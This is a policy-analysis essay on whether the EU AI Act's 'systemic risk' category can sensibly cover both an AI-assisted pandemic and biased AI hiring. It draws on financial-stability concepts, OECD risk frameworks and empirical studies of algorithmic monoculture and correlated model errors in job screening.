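# Can a single "systemic risk" category cover both catastrophic and diffuse AI harms?

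## The two harms and the category that joins them

A systemic risk is a risk to a whole system and not only to its parts. Economists used the term for banking crises long before it reached AI policy. In the European Union's AI Act, which has been in force since August 2024, the term has a narrower meaning of large-scale danger from the most capable AI models.

The "systemic risk" category covers two very different kinds of harm. Catastrophic harms, such as a pandemic, are very large and sudden and come from one event or a few. Diffuse harms, such as biased hiring, consist of many smaller injuries spread over many people, places or decisions. The category matters because companies whose models fall under it have extra duties. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that since 2 August 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, has had the power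 to enforce the EU AI Act's rules on AI models, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates the first formal requests to model companies to 24 August.

### Two cases

Suppose a person who wants to kill many people has some training in biology, but too little to produce a dangerous virus. An AI model supplies the missing advice and corrects mistakes as they come up. The person releases the virus, and it spreads around the world. Call this Case A.

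In Case B, several hundred employers buy software that reads job applications and selects applicants to interview. All of it runs on one model, which rejects members of one ethnic group slightly more often than equally qualified applicants from outside the group. Suppose 200,000 members of the group apply in a year, and the model passes 27% of them when it would pass 30% of comparable applicants outside it. Then 6,000 people a year miss an interview because of the bias.

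| | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| Number of events | One release | Hundreds of thousands of separate decisions |
| Size of each injury | Death or serious illness | A lost interview, sometimes a lost job |
| Intent | The attacker means to kill | Usually nobody means any harm |
| Visibility | Plain to everyone within weeks or months, though the model's part may stay hidden | Shows up only in statistics over many applicants |
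| Reversibility | None for the dead | Partial: an employer can reopen a decision, but lost pay and experience are hard to restore |
| Who could prevent it | Chiefly the company behind the model | That company, the software firm and every employer |

In Case A, all the infections trace back to one act, and stopping it would prevent them all, whereas Case B has no single point at which someone could prevent all the harm. The number of victims does not by itself separate the cases, since a pandemic also consists of individual infections.

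This harm is also much harder to see. The model rejects 146,000 members of the group, 140,000 of whom would have been rejected even at the higher rate, so applicants can't tell from a rejection letter whether the bias changed their result. A single employer can't easily detect the bias either. With 400 applicants from the group, it would expect to interview 120 at the fair rate and 108 at the biased one, and chance alone often produces a gap of that size.

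Both cases are risks in the ordinary sense and in the Act's. The European Commission's *Article 3* page defines risk as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity, and the two are usually multiplied. If Case A has a one in 10,000 chance of happening each year and would kill ten million people, the product is 1,000 deaths a year. For Case B, the probability is close to one and the product is 6,000 missed interviews a year. The same formula covers both harms, but the results are in different units and mean different things. Case B's figure is roughly what happens every year, while Case A's would not match any actual year, because either nobody dies or ten million people do.

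The two halves of the formula, severity and probability, are also hard to estimate for different harms. Carey (2025), in *Regulating Uncertainty*, an article on the Act's use of the concept, argues that threats to fundamental rights are more diffuse and harder to quantify than threats to life. That is right about severity, since there is no agreed scale for how serious a lost interview is. For probability, the reverse is closer to the truth. An auditor with the hiring data can measure the gap, but there is no record of AI-assisted pandemics from which to estimate a rate.

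### Models, providers and deployers

The Act's rules on systemic risk apply to general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks competently and which other firms can build into their own products. According to Steptoe's *EU AI Act obligations for GPAI models now applicable*, the AI Office, the Commission's unit for supervising AI, uses a rule of thumb: a model is general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (FLOP) and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. A FLOP is a single arithmetic step, such as one multiplication.

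A model is the trained core of an AI system. The system is the finished product around it, such as a chatbot or a program that ranks applications, which the Act regulates separately. According to the European Commission's Q&A *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, the rules for systems depend on the context of use, while the rules for models apply whatever the eventual use.

A provider develops a model or system, or has someone develop it, and puts it on the market under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority. Case B involves the model's provider, the software firm that builds the screening tool on the model (a "downstream provider" under the Act) and the employers, who are deployers. In Case A, a lone attacker at home is probably not a deployer, because the definition excludes anyone who uses AI in a personal, non-professional activity. Criminal law covers the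 attacker, and the Act can reach only the model's provider, who usually runs the chatbot as well.

Case B, by contrast, also falls under the Act's rules for "high-risk" uses, which include recruitment. These rules impose duties on the makers and users of the screening tool whether or not the underlying model poses a systemic risk. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed those duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and the National Law Review lists employment among the uses affected. Until then, the Act's model-level rules offer the applicants in Case B the most protection, if they cover that harm at all.

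### The definition, clause by clause

Article 3(65) of the Act, in the European Commission's text, defines systemic risk in a single sentence. The 2026 amendments left it alone.

The sentence begins with a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models". High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. Case A fits well if weaker models could not have given the same help. Case B fits less easily because an old or small model can be just as biased. Lawyers dispute how much the words "specific to" exclude.

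The risk must also have "a significant impact on the Union market", meaning the EU's single market. A pandemic plainly would. Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026) argue in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* that biased hiring does too, because it keeps employers from matching workers to the jobs that suit them best.

The impact may be due to the models' reach, or to actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to "public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights, or the society as a whole". Case A falls under health and security, and Case B under fundamental rights and arguably reach.

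Finally, the risk must be one "that can be propagated at scale across the value chain", which runs from the model's provider through the firms that build on the model to the people who use the results. Case B clearly fits. Hacker and colleagues describe how a leading language model's biased outputs would affect hiring, lending and content moderation together, because hundreds of products use the same model. Case A fits less easily, because the virus spreads from person to person rather than through the value chain, and the dangerous advice may have gone to a single user. It meets the clause only if what spreads is the capability itself, available in every product that contains the model. Each harm therefore easily meets all but one of the four clauses, and the difficult clause is different for each.

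The legislators clearly meant to include both. The text on the European Commission's *Recital 110* page lists examples of systemic risk. Recitals form the Act's preamble and explain the law without creating duties of their own. The examples include offensive hacking, loss of human control, models that copy themselves, and models that may lower the barriers to making chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The same sentence also lists "harmful bias and discrimination with risks to individuals, communities or societies", disinformation and threats to privacy.

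Recital 110 also states that systemic risks "increase with model capabilities and model reach", which hints at why one list could hold all this. Case A depends mostly on capability, because a model without knowledge of virology is no use to the attacker. Case B depends mostly on reach, because six people or 6,000 can lose an interview to the same three-point gap, depending on how many employers use the model.

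The Commission has been less consistent about its examples. In December 2024, the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) illustrated systemic risk with weapons development, loss of control and "harmful discrimination or disinformation at scale". By spring 2025, the Commission had reduced these examples to weapons and loss of control, although the law had not changed.

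### Which models, and which duties

EU law classifies a model as posing systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities, and presumes that it has them once its training has taken more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP). The European Commission's *Article 51* page sets out this rule and the Commission's power to change the figure. In 2025 the Commission estimated that such a training run cost tens of millions of euros. By about the middle of that year, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI development, had identified 33 publicly disclosed models above the threshold. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts between 103 and 306 by the end of 2028. According to the Commission's *Article 52* page, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition, but may argue that its model should not be classified as posing systemic risk.

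This test applies whether the worry is a pandemic or a hiring tool, and once a model crosses the threshold, the category covers all the systemic risks it may pose. Carey objects that the result is all or nothing, whereas the Act grades AI systems in tiers. The test can also miss diffuse harm, because a screening model trained with a tenth of the threshold compute could do everything that Case B describes without triggering the presumption. The Commission can designate such a model if its impact is equivalent, using criteria that include its number of users, but that takes a separate decision for each model.

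*Article 55*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, sets four duties for providers of models in the class. They must evaluate the model, including through adversarial testing, where testers deliberately try to make it misbehave. They must assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level, including the sources of those risks. They must track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay. They must also protect the model and the hardware it runs on against cyberattack. Providers may rely on a code of practice to show that they comply.

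The wording is broad enough for either case, though parts of it matter far more in one. Cybersecurity matters a great deal in Case A, because a thief who copies the model can remove its safeguards, but it hardly matters in Case B. The duty to report incidents covers both, because the Act's definition of a serious incident includes a person's death and also a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights. But a provider can report only what it knows about, and it may never learn of the bias in Case B.

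### A shared label, a shared process, shared rules

Someone who says that both cases belong under "systemic risk" could mean three things, and the arguments for them are different.

The mildest claim is that the two harms can share a label, which requires only a common property worth naming, for instance that each damages a system many people depend on. A stronger claim is that they can share an assessment process, meaning that the same steps of finding a risk, estimating it, deciding whether it is tolerable and checking the remedy would give sensible answers for both. The strongest claim is that they can share rules, with the same triggers, safeguards and standard for acceptable risk.

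One can accept "systemic risk" as a label for both kinds of harm and still reject the rules attached to it. Doctors reasonably class both the common cold and Ebola as infectious diseases, and for each they ask what causes it, how it spreads and whom the patient has met, but hospitals don't isolate everyone with a cold.

The same is true of the two AI cases. A filter that stops a model from helping anyone make viruses more dangerous would reduce the risk in Case A but do nothing for the job applicants in Case B. A yearly comparison of interview rates by ethnic group is the obvious check on Case B, but it would not stop the attacker in Case A. If the best safeguards against one harm do nothing about the other, using the same safeguards for both must fail at least one set of victims, whatever the two harms have in common.

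Article 55 imposes the same duty for catastrophic and diffuse harms, since providers must "assess and mitigate" systemic risks of every kind. But the duty is so general that it sets up a shared process, leaving providers to choose the safeguards and the specific rules still to be filled in.

Hacker and colleagues want to separate the label from the rules in another way, by having the law distinguish the concept of systemic risk from the set of models whose providers have duties under Article 55. Legislators could then limit the duties to some models for practical reasons, such as sparing small firms or focusing enforcement where the danger is greatest, without implying that other models can't pose a systemic risk.

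The separation is harder to keep under the current Act, because once a harm counts as a systemic risk, the provider of a covered model has to assess and mitigate it or risk a fine. Both sides therefore have reasons to argue over the term that have little to do with its meaning. A company that fears an open-ended duty to look for discrimination will want a narrow definition, while a campaigner who wants somebody to look for it will want a wide one.

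## What "systemic" means in finance and in the OECD's 2003 report

Kaufman and Scott's *What Is Systemic Risk* (2003) defines systemic risk as the risk of "breakdowns in an entire system, as opposed to breakdowns in individual parts", a definition that later writers often quote. The sign of such a breakdown is comovement, their term for most or all of the parts failing together. In banking, that means a cluster of bank failures in one country or several.

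### Shocks, chains and runs

Kaufman and Scott found three ideas of how a whole system can fail. The simplest is a large shock, such as a collapse in house prices, that hurts most banks at almost the same time. Another is a chain of failures, in which Bank A can't repay Bank B, the loss exceeds B's capital (the owners' money that absorbs losses), and B then can't repay Bank C. Eddie George, then governor of the Bank of England, compared such banks to roped mountaineers, one of whom can drag the others off the rock face.

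The remaining idea is a weaker spillover, which can happen even if the banks owe each other nothing. For example, one bank fails after lending heavily to property developers, and depositors elsewhere wonder which other banks did the same. Finding out takes time, so they withdraw their money before they know, and the run drains cash even from banks that made no such loans.

In contagion, a failure spreads from one part of a system to the next, as in the chain. In common exposure, many parts fail together because they depend on the same thing, without one failure causing another. A run combines the two, because depositors suspect banks with similar exposures and their withdrawals then spread the damage.

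Kaufman and Scott thought the fear of chains of bank failures was exaggerated. When Continental Illinois, the seventh-largest bank in the United States, failed in 1984, nearly 2,300 other banks had deposits with it or had lent it money. The federal deposit insurer covered every creditor, so none of those banks lost anything. Congressional staff calculated that 27 banks would have become insolvent if creditors had lost 60 cents on the dollar, and none if they had lost 10 cents, which was still more than twice the loss the insurer actually bore. Historically, trouble did spread between American banks, but almost only to banks with similar exposures.

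They wrote five years before the 2008 crash, when the bankruptcy of the investment bank Lehman Brothers convinced governments that the whole financial system might collapse. Their doubts about contagion have probably held up less well than their point about similar exposures. VoxEU's *We are all macroprudentialists now*, written after the crash, treats common exposures as critical because they explain why institutions can fail together.

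Common exposure is also the financial idea closest to Case B, because the bias appears at every employer that uses the model, although no employer passes it to another. Case A is contagion in the medical sense.

### One bank and the whole system

The two mechanisms call for different kinds of supervision. Borio (2003), in *Towards a macroprudential framework for financial supervision and regulation?*, separates two jobs of a bank supervisor. The microprudential job is to limit the risk that any single bank fails, mainly to protect its depositors. The macroprudential job is to limit crises that reduce the output of the whole economy.

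Borio compares the banks in an economy to the shares in an investor's portfolio. An investor concerned with the total loss has to know how likely the shares are to fall together, while one who judges each share separately can ignore this. The macroprudential supervisor therefore first decides how much loss the system can bear, then sets each bank's requirements according to how much it contributes to that loss. The microprudential supervisor sets requirements for each bank separately, and the risk to the system is whatever results from those decisions.

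On this view, safe banks are neither necessary nor sufficient for a safe financial system. One bank, or even several, can fail without much harm to the economy. In a downturn, a prudent bank makes itself safer by lending less and selling assets, but if every bank does this, prices fall further and they may all end up worse off.

Borio also has a practical reason for separating the protection of depositors from the protection of the financial system. A supervisor who tries to prevent every failure removes everyone else's reason to check whether a bank is sound, which makes a crisis more likely. He would rather protect small depositors through limited insurance schemes and aim supervision at the system as a whole.

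Banking is thus a precedent for different rules within one field of risk. Depositors at a failed bank get their insured money back whether or not there is a wider crisis. Similarly, a job applicant rejected by a biased model could have a remedy without proof that the labour market is in danger.

The precedent gives less support to treating Case B as a threat to the system. Supervisors care about banks failing together because ten failures in a week do far more damage than ten failures spread over ten years. Case B's total would be 6,000 missed interviews even if every employer used a different program with the same three-point gap. A shared model makes the errors coincide, but someone still has to show that this does extra harm.

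### The OECD's wider concept

*Emerging Risks in the 21st Century* (2003), a report by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), extended the term beyond banking. It defines a systemic risk as one that affects "the systems on which society depends", such as health, transport, the environment and telecommunications. Its contrasting example is car accidents, which hurt individuals but have only an isolated effect on society. The OECD studied five clusters of risk: natural disasters, technological accidents, infectious diseases, food safety and terrorism. It left out financial markets almost entirely.

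The project ran from 2000 to 2002, in the years of mad cow disease and the attacks of 11 September 2001. The OECD wanted governments to manage large hazards as a connected whole, from assessment and prevention through emergency response to recovery. It also wanted them to notice that forces such as the growth of very large cities, climate change and economic concentration were raising many risks at once. The OECD was arguing for a shared process, with recommendations on coordination, early warning, public trust and research, and did not propose a single set of safeguards for floods and terrorism.

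Case A fits the concept as both an infectious disease and terrorism. Case B fits badly, because the OECD was concerned with threats to life and health, property, infrastructure and the environment, and unequal treatment is none of these. The OECD also set aside events whose timing, place and scale are reasonably predictable, such as an ageing population, and treated them as trends that shape other risks. A bias that denies about 6,000 people an interview every year looks more like a trend than a hazard. The OECD's analysis does include inequality, but as something that leaves people more exposed to other dangers.

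The OECD's 2003 report gives some support for counting diffuse harms as systemic. The OECD warned that concentration and lost diversity "aggregate" risks and can leave no alternative when a vital component fails, and it urged governments to promote diversity. A labour market that selects people with one model has lost diversity in this way. The OECD also treated infectious disease as systemic, because health care is a system that everyone needs, even though the deaths occurred one at a time and in fairly predictable numbers. It put those deaths at around 13 million a year, mostly from familiar illnesses such as measles, tuberculosis and malaria, compared with an average of 8,000 a year in technological disasters during the 1990s.

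### Objections and replies

Renn, Lucas and colleagues (2017), in *Things are different today*, object that the OECD's definition doesn't specify how large the impact must be, how many people make up a "society", or how heavily those people must depend on the system. They find no answers to these questions in the OECD's work and doubt that plausible ones exist.

A concept with vague boundaries can still be useful. Doctors can disagree about when an outbreak becomes an epidemic and still make good use of the word. Vagueness is a bigger problem for the AI Act, a law that carries heavy fines, than for the OECD, which was urging governments to look for weak points.

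The OECD has also given partial answers since 2003. The OECD (2014) recommended that governments manage "critical risks", the threats of greatest strategic significance, which it ranks by their probability and by the national significance of the disruption they cause. This makes the nation the relevant society and drops the test of dependence, but each government must still decide what is nationally significant. The recommendation covers sudden events such as earthquakes, gradual ones such as pandemics, and "steady-state" risks such as organised crime. Including steady-state risks matters for Case B because it allows a harm that never stops or peaks to count as critical. It is doubtful, though, that 6,000 missed interviews a year would be significant enough. Early this year, the OECD (2026) consulted the public on a revised version that incorporates lessons from COVID-19.

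Renn and colleagues have a different complaint about Kaufman and Scott's definition, which they find far too broad. It would cover a lit match, a dying animal or a single bankrupt firm, since each is an entire system that breaks down while most of its parts break down together. But Kaufman and Scott were writing about banks, and their next sentence applies the definition to clusters of bank failures, so readers would not take it to include matches. That defence holds only if readers know which system is meant. When the phrase is applied to AI, somebody has to name the system, such as the hiring market, the health service or society at large. The International Risk Governance Council (IRGC), which advises on risk policy, makes exploring the system and defining its boundaries the first step in its *Guidelines for the Governance of Systemic Risks*.

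The term's vagueness also troubled economists in banking. *Defining Systemic Risk Operationally* reviews research from the six years since Kaufman and Scott's article to see whether regulators could use the term to identify dangerous firms in advance. It concludes that the term was "as vague and amorphous" as before.

An essay on the OECD's report in the magazine Limn raises a political concern. If modern life is inseparable from networks that can carry a failure anywhere, disaster seems possible at any time, with no one in particular causing it. The result is "generalized and highly diffuse anxiety", and people forget that human choices create these risks and can still change them.

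This is partly unfair to the OECD, which listed "defining clearly who is in charge of safety" among the main tasks for governments. But *Strategies to Govern Systemic Risks*, a later OECD chapter on its work and that of the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis, concedes that complex networks may diffuse responsibility and that unclear liability narrows the choice of remedies. It favours sharing responsibility across government, business and the public, which doesn't settle who pays when something goes wrong.

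The worry seems more serious for Case B, because the provider, the software firm and the employers can each blame the others, and calling the bias "systemic" may make that easier. After a pandemic, by contrast, there is an attacker to catch and a provider to question.

### Cascades, and a list of AI risks

The same OECD chapter sharpens the 2003 concept by describing systemic risk as the potential for impacts to cascade through economic, social and ecological systems. It attributes this risk to interactions between the elements of a system. This version excludes harms that are merely widespread, which makes Case B harder to include. In the OECD's later *Framework on management of emerging critical risks*, "systemic" is only one of three traits, alongside "transboundary" and "highly uncertain".

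The OECD's work on AI has mostly not relied on a definition of "systemic" risk. According to the OECD's *Implementing the Framework on Management of Emerging Critical Risks*, its Expert Group on AI Futures reviewed about 250 sources, listed 36 possible risks, and asked its members to rate each one for importance and for how much anyone could do about it. After further discussion, the group chose the ten priorities in the OECD's *Assessing potential future artificial intelligence risks, benefits and policy imperatives* (2024). The list includes disasters in critical systems and sophisticated cyberattacks, as well as invasive surveillance and worsening inequality. Neither engineered pandemics nor biased hiring appears by name.

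The exercise is some evidence that experts can compare sudden and diffuse harms by answering the same questions about each, without first agreeing that both are systemic. It is weaker evidence that the resulting ranking is meaningful, because the ratings were opinions and nobody had to decide how many lost opportunities equal a death.

### Global, interconnected, non-linear and stochastic

Renn and colleagues build their own concept from clear cases: the financial crisis, climate change and the danger of a third world war. Systemic risks in their sense are global, and their causes are too intertwined to separate. The risks are also non-linear, meaning that effects are out of proportion to causes and often jump at a tipping point. They are stochastic too, meaning that chance plays a part, so more than one future is possible.

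The two AI cases differ most in non-linearity. Suppose 100 people catch the virus in Case A and each infects 1.5 others on average. The tenth round of infections then reaches about 5,800 people. If each person infects only 0.9 others, the tenth round reaches 35 and the outbreak is dying out. A modest change in people's behavior or in the virus makes the difference between a pandemic and a local tragedy. In Case B, doubling the number of applicants doubles the number of missed interviews, and there is no threshold beyond which the harm accelerates.

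The idea comes from physics, where a liquid can cool steadily and then freeze at a particular point. A social system may absorb slow changes for years until it becomes unstable, and then a small random event decides which way it goes. In the run-up to 2008, the slow changes included globalisation and rising private debt, and the random event was the quick sequence of dealings that ended in Lehman's bankruptcy. Renn and colleagues hold that people face a systemic risk when they believe that one of the possible outcomes at such a point is catastrophic. They call an outcome catastrophic if someone would not accept it in exchange for any amount of another good. For instance, some people would give up coral reefs for enough economic growth, while others never would.

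That last condition brings back some of the vagueness they criticise in the OECD's report, because it in effect leaves the person deciding to judge how bad the harm must be.

Their examples don't all clearly fit their criteria either. They name pandemics and the growing inequality between rich and poor among the risks that modern risk management handles poorly. A pandemic meets every condition, but inequality fits less clearly. In their account of the financial crisis, they treat it as a cause, because it fed the borrowing that preceded the crash. One could reply that inequality may itself build up to a political breaking point. Biased hiring would then be one small contributor among many, and it would be strange to call each contributor a systemic risk.

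Case B matches what they call a conventional risk, one where people can reasonably define the damage and its probability and design a specific remedy. Such risks can be large. Their example is Germany's roads, where annual deaths fell from 22,000 in 1972 to 3,700 in 2014 under insurance and safety rules. If biased hiring is also a conventional risk, ordinary regulation has a good record with harms of its kind.

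Renn has since worked with a broader definition. *Systemic Risks from Different Perspectives*, by Renn, Laubichler and colleagues, lists high complexity, multiple uncertainties, major ambiguities and effects on systems other than the one where the risk began. Case B fits better here, since people disagree about what fair selection requires, and lost pay can affect a family's housing and health. The paper is part of a special issue that the Research Institute for Sustainability announced in *Systemic Risk* (2022). The announcement mentions social inequality alongside pandemics, and the main finding is that systemic risks share characteristics that can guide their assessment and governance. That supports a shared process, but *Advancing Systemic Risk Assessment for Complex, Interdependent Systems*, a research agenda, points out that financial, physical and social consequences are hard to compare,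 and that deciding which matter most is a question of values.

### The two cases under each definition

AI policy also uses "systemic" in a looser sense. Carey points out that systemic risk in finance comes from links within the financial system, whereas the AI Act also covers harm from models' interaction with society, including the reinforcement of structural inequalities. According to *Lessons from complex systems science for AI governance*, the Act "arguably equates" systemic risk with large-scale harm and so overlooks cascades. That criticism is slightly too strong, because the Act's definition also requires that the risk can spread along the value chain. *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) also defines systemic risk by scale. It reviews 86 documents and sorts threats to entire societies or economies into 13 categories, including loss of control and structural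 discrimination.

The older meaning is also still used in the EU. In ESRB (2025), advisers to the European Systemic Risk Board, which oversees financial stability, examined how AI might create systemic risk, by which they meant a financial crisis.

| Meaning of "systemic" | Case A: pandemic | Case B: biased hiring |
|---|---|---|
| Breakdown of a whole system (Kaufman and Scott) | Yes, if hospitals and other vital services stop working | No: employers go on filling jobs |
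| Contagion | Yes, between people and then between services | No: employers don't pass the bias on |
| Common exposure | Partly: nobody is immune to a new virus | Yes: every employer relies on one model |
| Threat to a system that society depends on (OECD, 2003) | Yes | Doubtful: the harm is predictable, and unequal treatment isn't among the hazards |
| Nationally significant disruption (OECD, 2014) | Yes | Only if a steady harm of this size is significant enough |
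| Global, interconnected, non-linear, stochastic (Renn and colleagues) | Yes | No |
| Large-scale harm | Yes | Yes, if 6,000 people a year is large |

Catastrophic and diffuse AI harms both fit most easily under the "large-scale harm" meaning of "systemic", but that meaning gives the least information about how the harm comes about. A regulator who knows that a risk spreads by contagion can look for the link to cut, but knowing only that it is large doesn't help them decide what to do.

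### Systematic risk and systemic discrimination

Systemic risk is easily confused with systematic risk. In finance, systematic risk is the part of an investment's risk that comes from forces moving the whole market, such as a recession, so an investor can't escape it by buying many different shares. Idiosyncratic risk is the part specific to one company, such as a fraud. Even the journal that published Kaufman and Scott's article on systemic risk confused the two terms, printing "What is systematic risk?" at the top of its pages.

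Statisticians call an error systematic if it consistently goes in one direction. Case B's bias is systematic in this sense, because chance differences average out over 200,000 applications and the three-point gap remains. But an error can be consistent without endangering any system.

Systemic discrimination is discrimination built into the rules and routines of institutions. If a firm with 50 staff promotes only those who have never taken a long break from work, the rule holds back many mothers even if no manager is prejudiced. Yet it threatens no system on which society depends. The word "systemic" refers to the source of the harm in "systemic discrimination" and to what is harmed in "systemic risk".

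Some arguments for a single category of AI risk rely on this double meaning. A rough version is that AI makes discrimination systemic, the Act governs systemic risks, and so the Act should govern AI discrimination. The conclusion may be true, but it doesn't follow, because "systemic" means something different in each premise. Citing the examples in Recital 110 is a better argument, since legislators can define a legal term as they like, but the recital gives no reason to group bias with pandemics.

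Hacker and colleagues argue that biased hiring keeps employers from matching workers to suitable jobs. This argument doesn't depend on the pun, because it describes damage to the labour market itself. But it is a factual claim, and Case B's numbers don't establish it. A large economy could probably absorb 6,000 missed interviews a year without any visible effect on how well it fills jobs. The claim would be much stronger if the gap were 15 points, or if so many employers used the model that rejected applicants had nowhere else to apply.

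## When discrimination by AI is more than many separate wrongs

A rejected applicant can usually try another employer. The best argument for calling biased hiring systemic is that many employers use the same model, or models that make the same mistakes, so the same people are rejected everywhere. This is worse than the same number of rejections spread over more people. Once it happens to enough people, the labour market itself works less well, which harms others besides the applicants. Each step of this argument is open to challenge.

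### Ten employers, one model

Suppose ten employers each interview 50% of applicants from group X and 40% from group Y, and everyone applies to all ten. If the employers decide independently, the chance that an X applicant gets no interview is 0.5 to the tenth power, or about 0.1%. For a Y applicant it is 0.6 to the tenth power, or about 0.6%. If all ten employers use one model that makes the same decision each time, the chance of getting no interview rises to 50% for X applicants and 60% for Y applicants.

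| Per 1,000 applicants in each group | Group X | Group Y |
|---|---|---|
| Total rejections, in either case | 5,000 | 6,000 |
| People with no interview, ten independent screens | 1 | 6 |
| People with no interview, one shared model | 500 | 600 |

If employers screen independently, the average Y applicant gets four interviews and almost everyone gets at least one. If they share a model, 400 Y applicants get ten interviews each and 600 get none. Nobody can take ten jobs, so the extra interviews are worth little, while a single one could be worth a great deal to someone who has none.

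The example contains two harms that are easy to confuse, bias and the sharing of one model. Bias accounts for the difference between 500 and 600. Sharing accounts for most of the rest, since a fair shared model that passed half of each group would still leave 500 people in each with no interview. Sharing widens the absolute gap between the groups from about 5 people per 1,000 to 100, but it narrows the relative gap. Y applicants are six times as likely as X applicants to get no interview from independent screens, but only 1.2 times as likely with a shared model.

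Algorithmic monoculture means that many decision-makers rely on the same model or on very similar ones. Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan defined the term in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021), by analogy with farms that plant a single crop and can lose all of it to one disease. They were mainly concerned that employers may end up with worse staff. In 2022, Creel and Hellman focused on the applicants. According to *Algorithmic Pluralism* (2023), they argued that "systemic exclusion", meaning rejection everywhere, is unfair at scale even if the algorithm is accurate overall.

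*Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) measures the idea by dividing the share of people who fail with every decision-maker by the share who would if the decisions were independent. A result of 1 means that no more people are excluded everywhere than would be by chance. In the ten-employer example, the shared model gives a result of 512 for group X and 99 for group Y. Y's result is lower, although the group fares worse, because more of its members would fail everywhere by chance. The measure tracks how far decisions coincide, so it has to be read alongside a measure of bias.

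They also widened the term to cover systems that share only some components, and tested whether such sharing makes outcomes more alike. Sharing training data often did, across three datasets used to study fairness. Results were mixed for systems built on one foundation model, a large general model that others adapt. Outcomes were more alike when developers trained only a small final layer than when they retrained the model itself. In Case B, therefore, how the software firm adapts the provider's model could affect how many people fail everywhere.

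### How often models agree

Employers choose among many products, so the argument depends on how similar those products are. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 language models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. With three wrong options per question, random guessing would have produced a match a third of the time. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when different companies had built them.

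The October 2026 legal benchmark *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* found even more agreement. Models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of questions, but a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

Exam questions are a poor substitute for hiring, so Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate 60 résumés against 30 job descriptions. They simulated employers that each picked a model at random and interviewed the top quarter of applicants. Even with 20 employers, about 20% of applicants got no interview, compared with 0.3% if the decisions had been independent. Some of those rejections may have been fair, since a few résumés may not suit any of the jobs.

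In *Monocultural Biases*, Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026) tried to separate models' agreement about merit from shared bias. They tested ten models, each in a base version, trained only to predict text, and a post-trained version, trained further to make it more useful. Each model chose between two invented job applicants, across 76 occupations. The researchers varied one applicant's name and graduation date to signal race, sex and age. They counted that applicant as excluded if at least nine of the ten models chose the rival more than half the time.

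The base models excluded 5.6% of applicants and the post-trained models 17.3%, whereas ten coin tosses would exclude about 1%. Most of the increase was unrelated to demographic bias and probably came from post-training making the models better at recognising relevant skills and education. Bias explains why the rate varied between demographic groups, from 12.2% to 21.7%. The rate averaged 20.1% for older applicants and 14.5% for younger ones, while most models favoured Black and female applicants.

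These figures probably overstate exclusion in real life. All ten models compared the applicant with the same rival for the same job, whereas someone who applies to ten employers would face different competitors each time. The models were also small enough to run on a single chip, and employers may use larger ones.

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) analyzes about 4.2 million real applications to 156 employers that used the same vendor, pymetrics, between 2018 and 2022. Applicants played online games, and a model for each position compared their play with that of current employees. Among people who applied to four positions, 10% were recommended for none, compared with the roughly 3% expected if the four decisions were independent and each had the average rejection rate of 42%. Among those who applied to ten, 4% were recommended for none.

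For comparison, the researchers reanalysed an earlier experiment that sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large American companies. The share of applicants rejected by every company they applied to matched what independent decisions would produce. The two datasets cover different jobs and countries, so the comparison is only suggestive, but it is the best evidence that a common vendor links the decisions of separate employers.

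Applicants were rarely assessed by exactly the same model twice. A more likely cause is that pymetrics kept each person's game results for 330 days and reused them for every application, so even employers with different models had a common exposure, in the financial sense, to the same results.

The effect is also far weaker than in the ten-employer example. In a test of 939 applicants on 495 pymetrics models, every applicant passed at least 52. In a more realistic simulation, an applicant needed 25 applications to bring the risk of failing everywhere below 0.1%, compared with 10 if decisions were independent. The extra applications burden job seekers but don't lock them out of the market.

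The bias also varied between positions. Overall, pymetrics recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants. The ratio of these rates is about nine-tenths, above the four-fifths threshold that American regulators use as a rule of thumb for suspecting discrimination. But 10.6% of positions fell below the threshold for Black applicants by a statistically significant margin, and those positions received about a quarter of Black applicants' applications. Two employers with the same vendor could therefore treat the same group quite differently, unlike the employers in Case B.

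### A fixed number of jobs

The most damaging objection to the argument is that monoculture doesn't change how many jobs there are. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) makes this objection at length, and Raghavan helped define the term "monoculture". Suppose 100 people want 90 jobs. Ten will be left without one whether or not the employers share an algorithm. If every employer ranks the same woman first, she takes one job and the other employers move on to the next name, so a rejection by one employer doesn't imply a rejection by all.

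The ten-employer example leaves this out because its employers interview a fixed share of applicants and never go back for more. With a shared model, they would all interview the same people, most of whom could accept only one offer, and would still have vacancies afterward.

Monoculture can help some applicants. In a simulated market with 60 applicants and 30 single-vacancy employers, Kim and colleagues found that successful applicants got jobs they liked better when every employer used the same model, because the favoured candidates received several offers and could choose. Sending out many applications also brought less advantage, which is good for people who lack the time or money to apply widely. When employers' preferences were random, someone who applied to all 30 was about seven times as likely to find work as someone who applied to one, but only about twice as likely when the employers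 shared a model.

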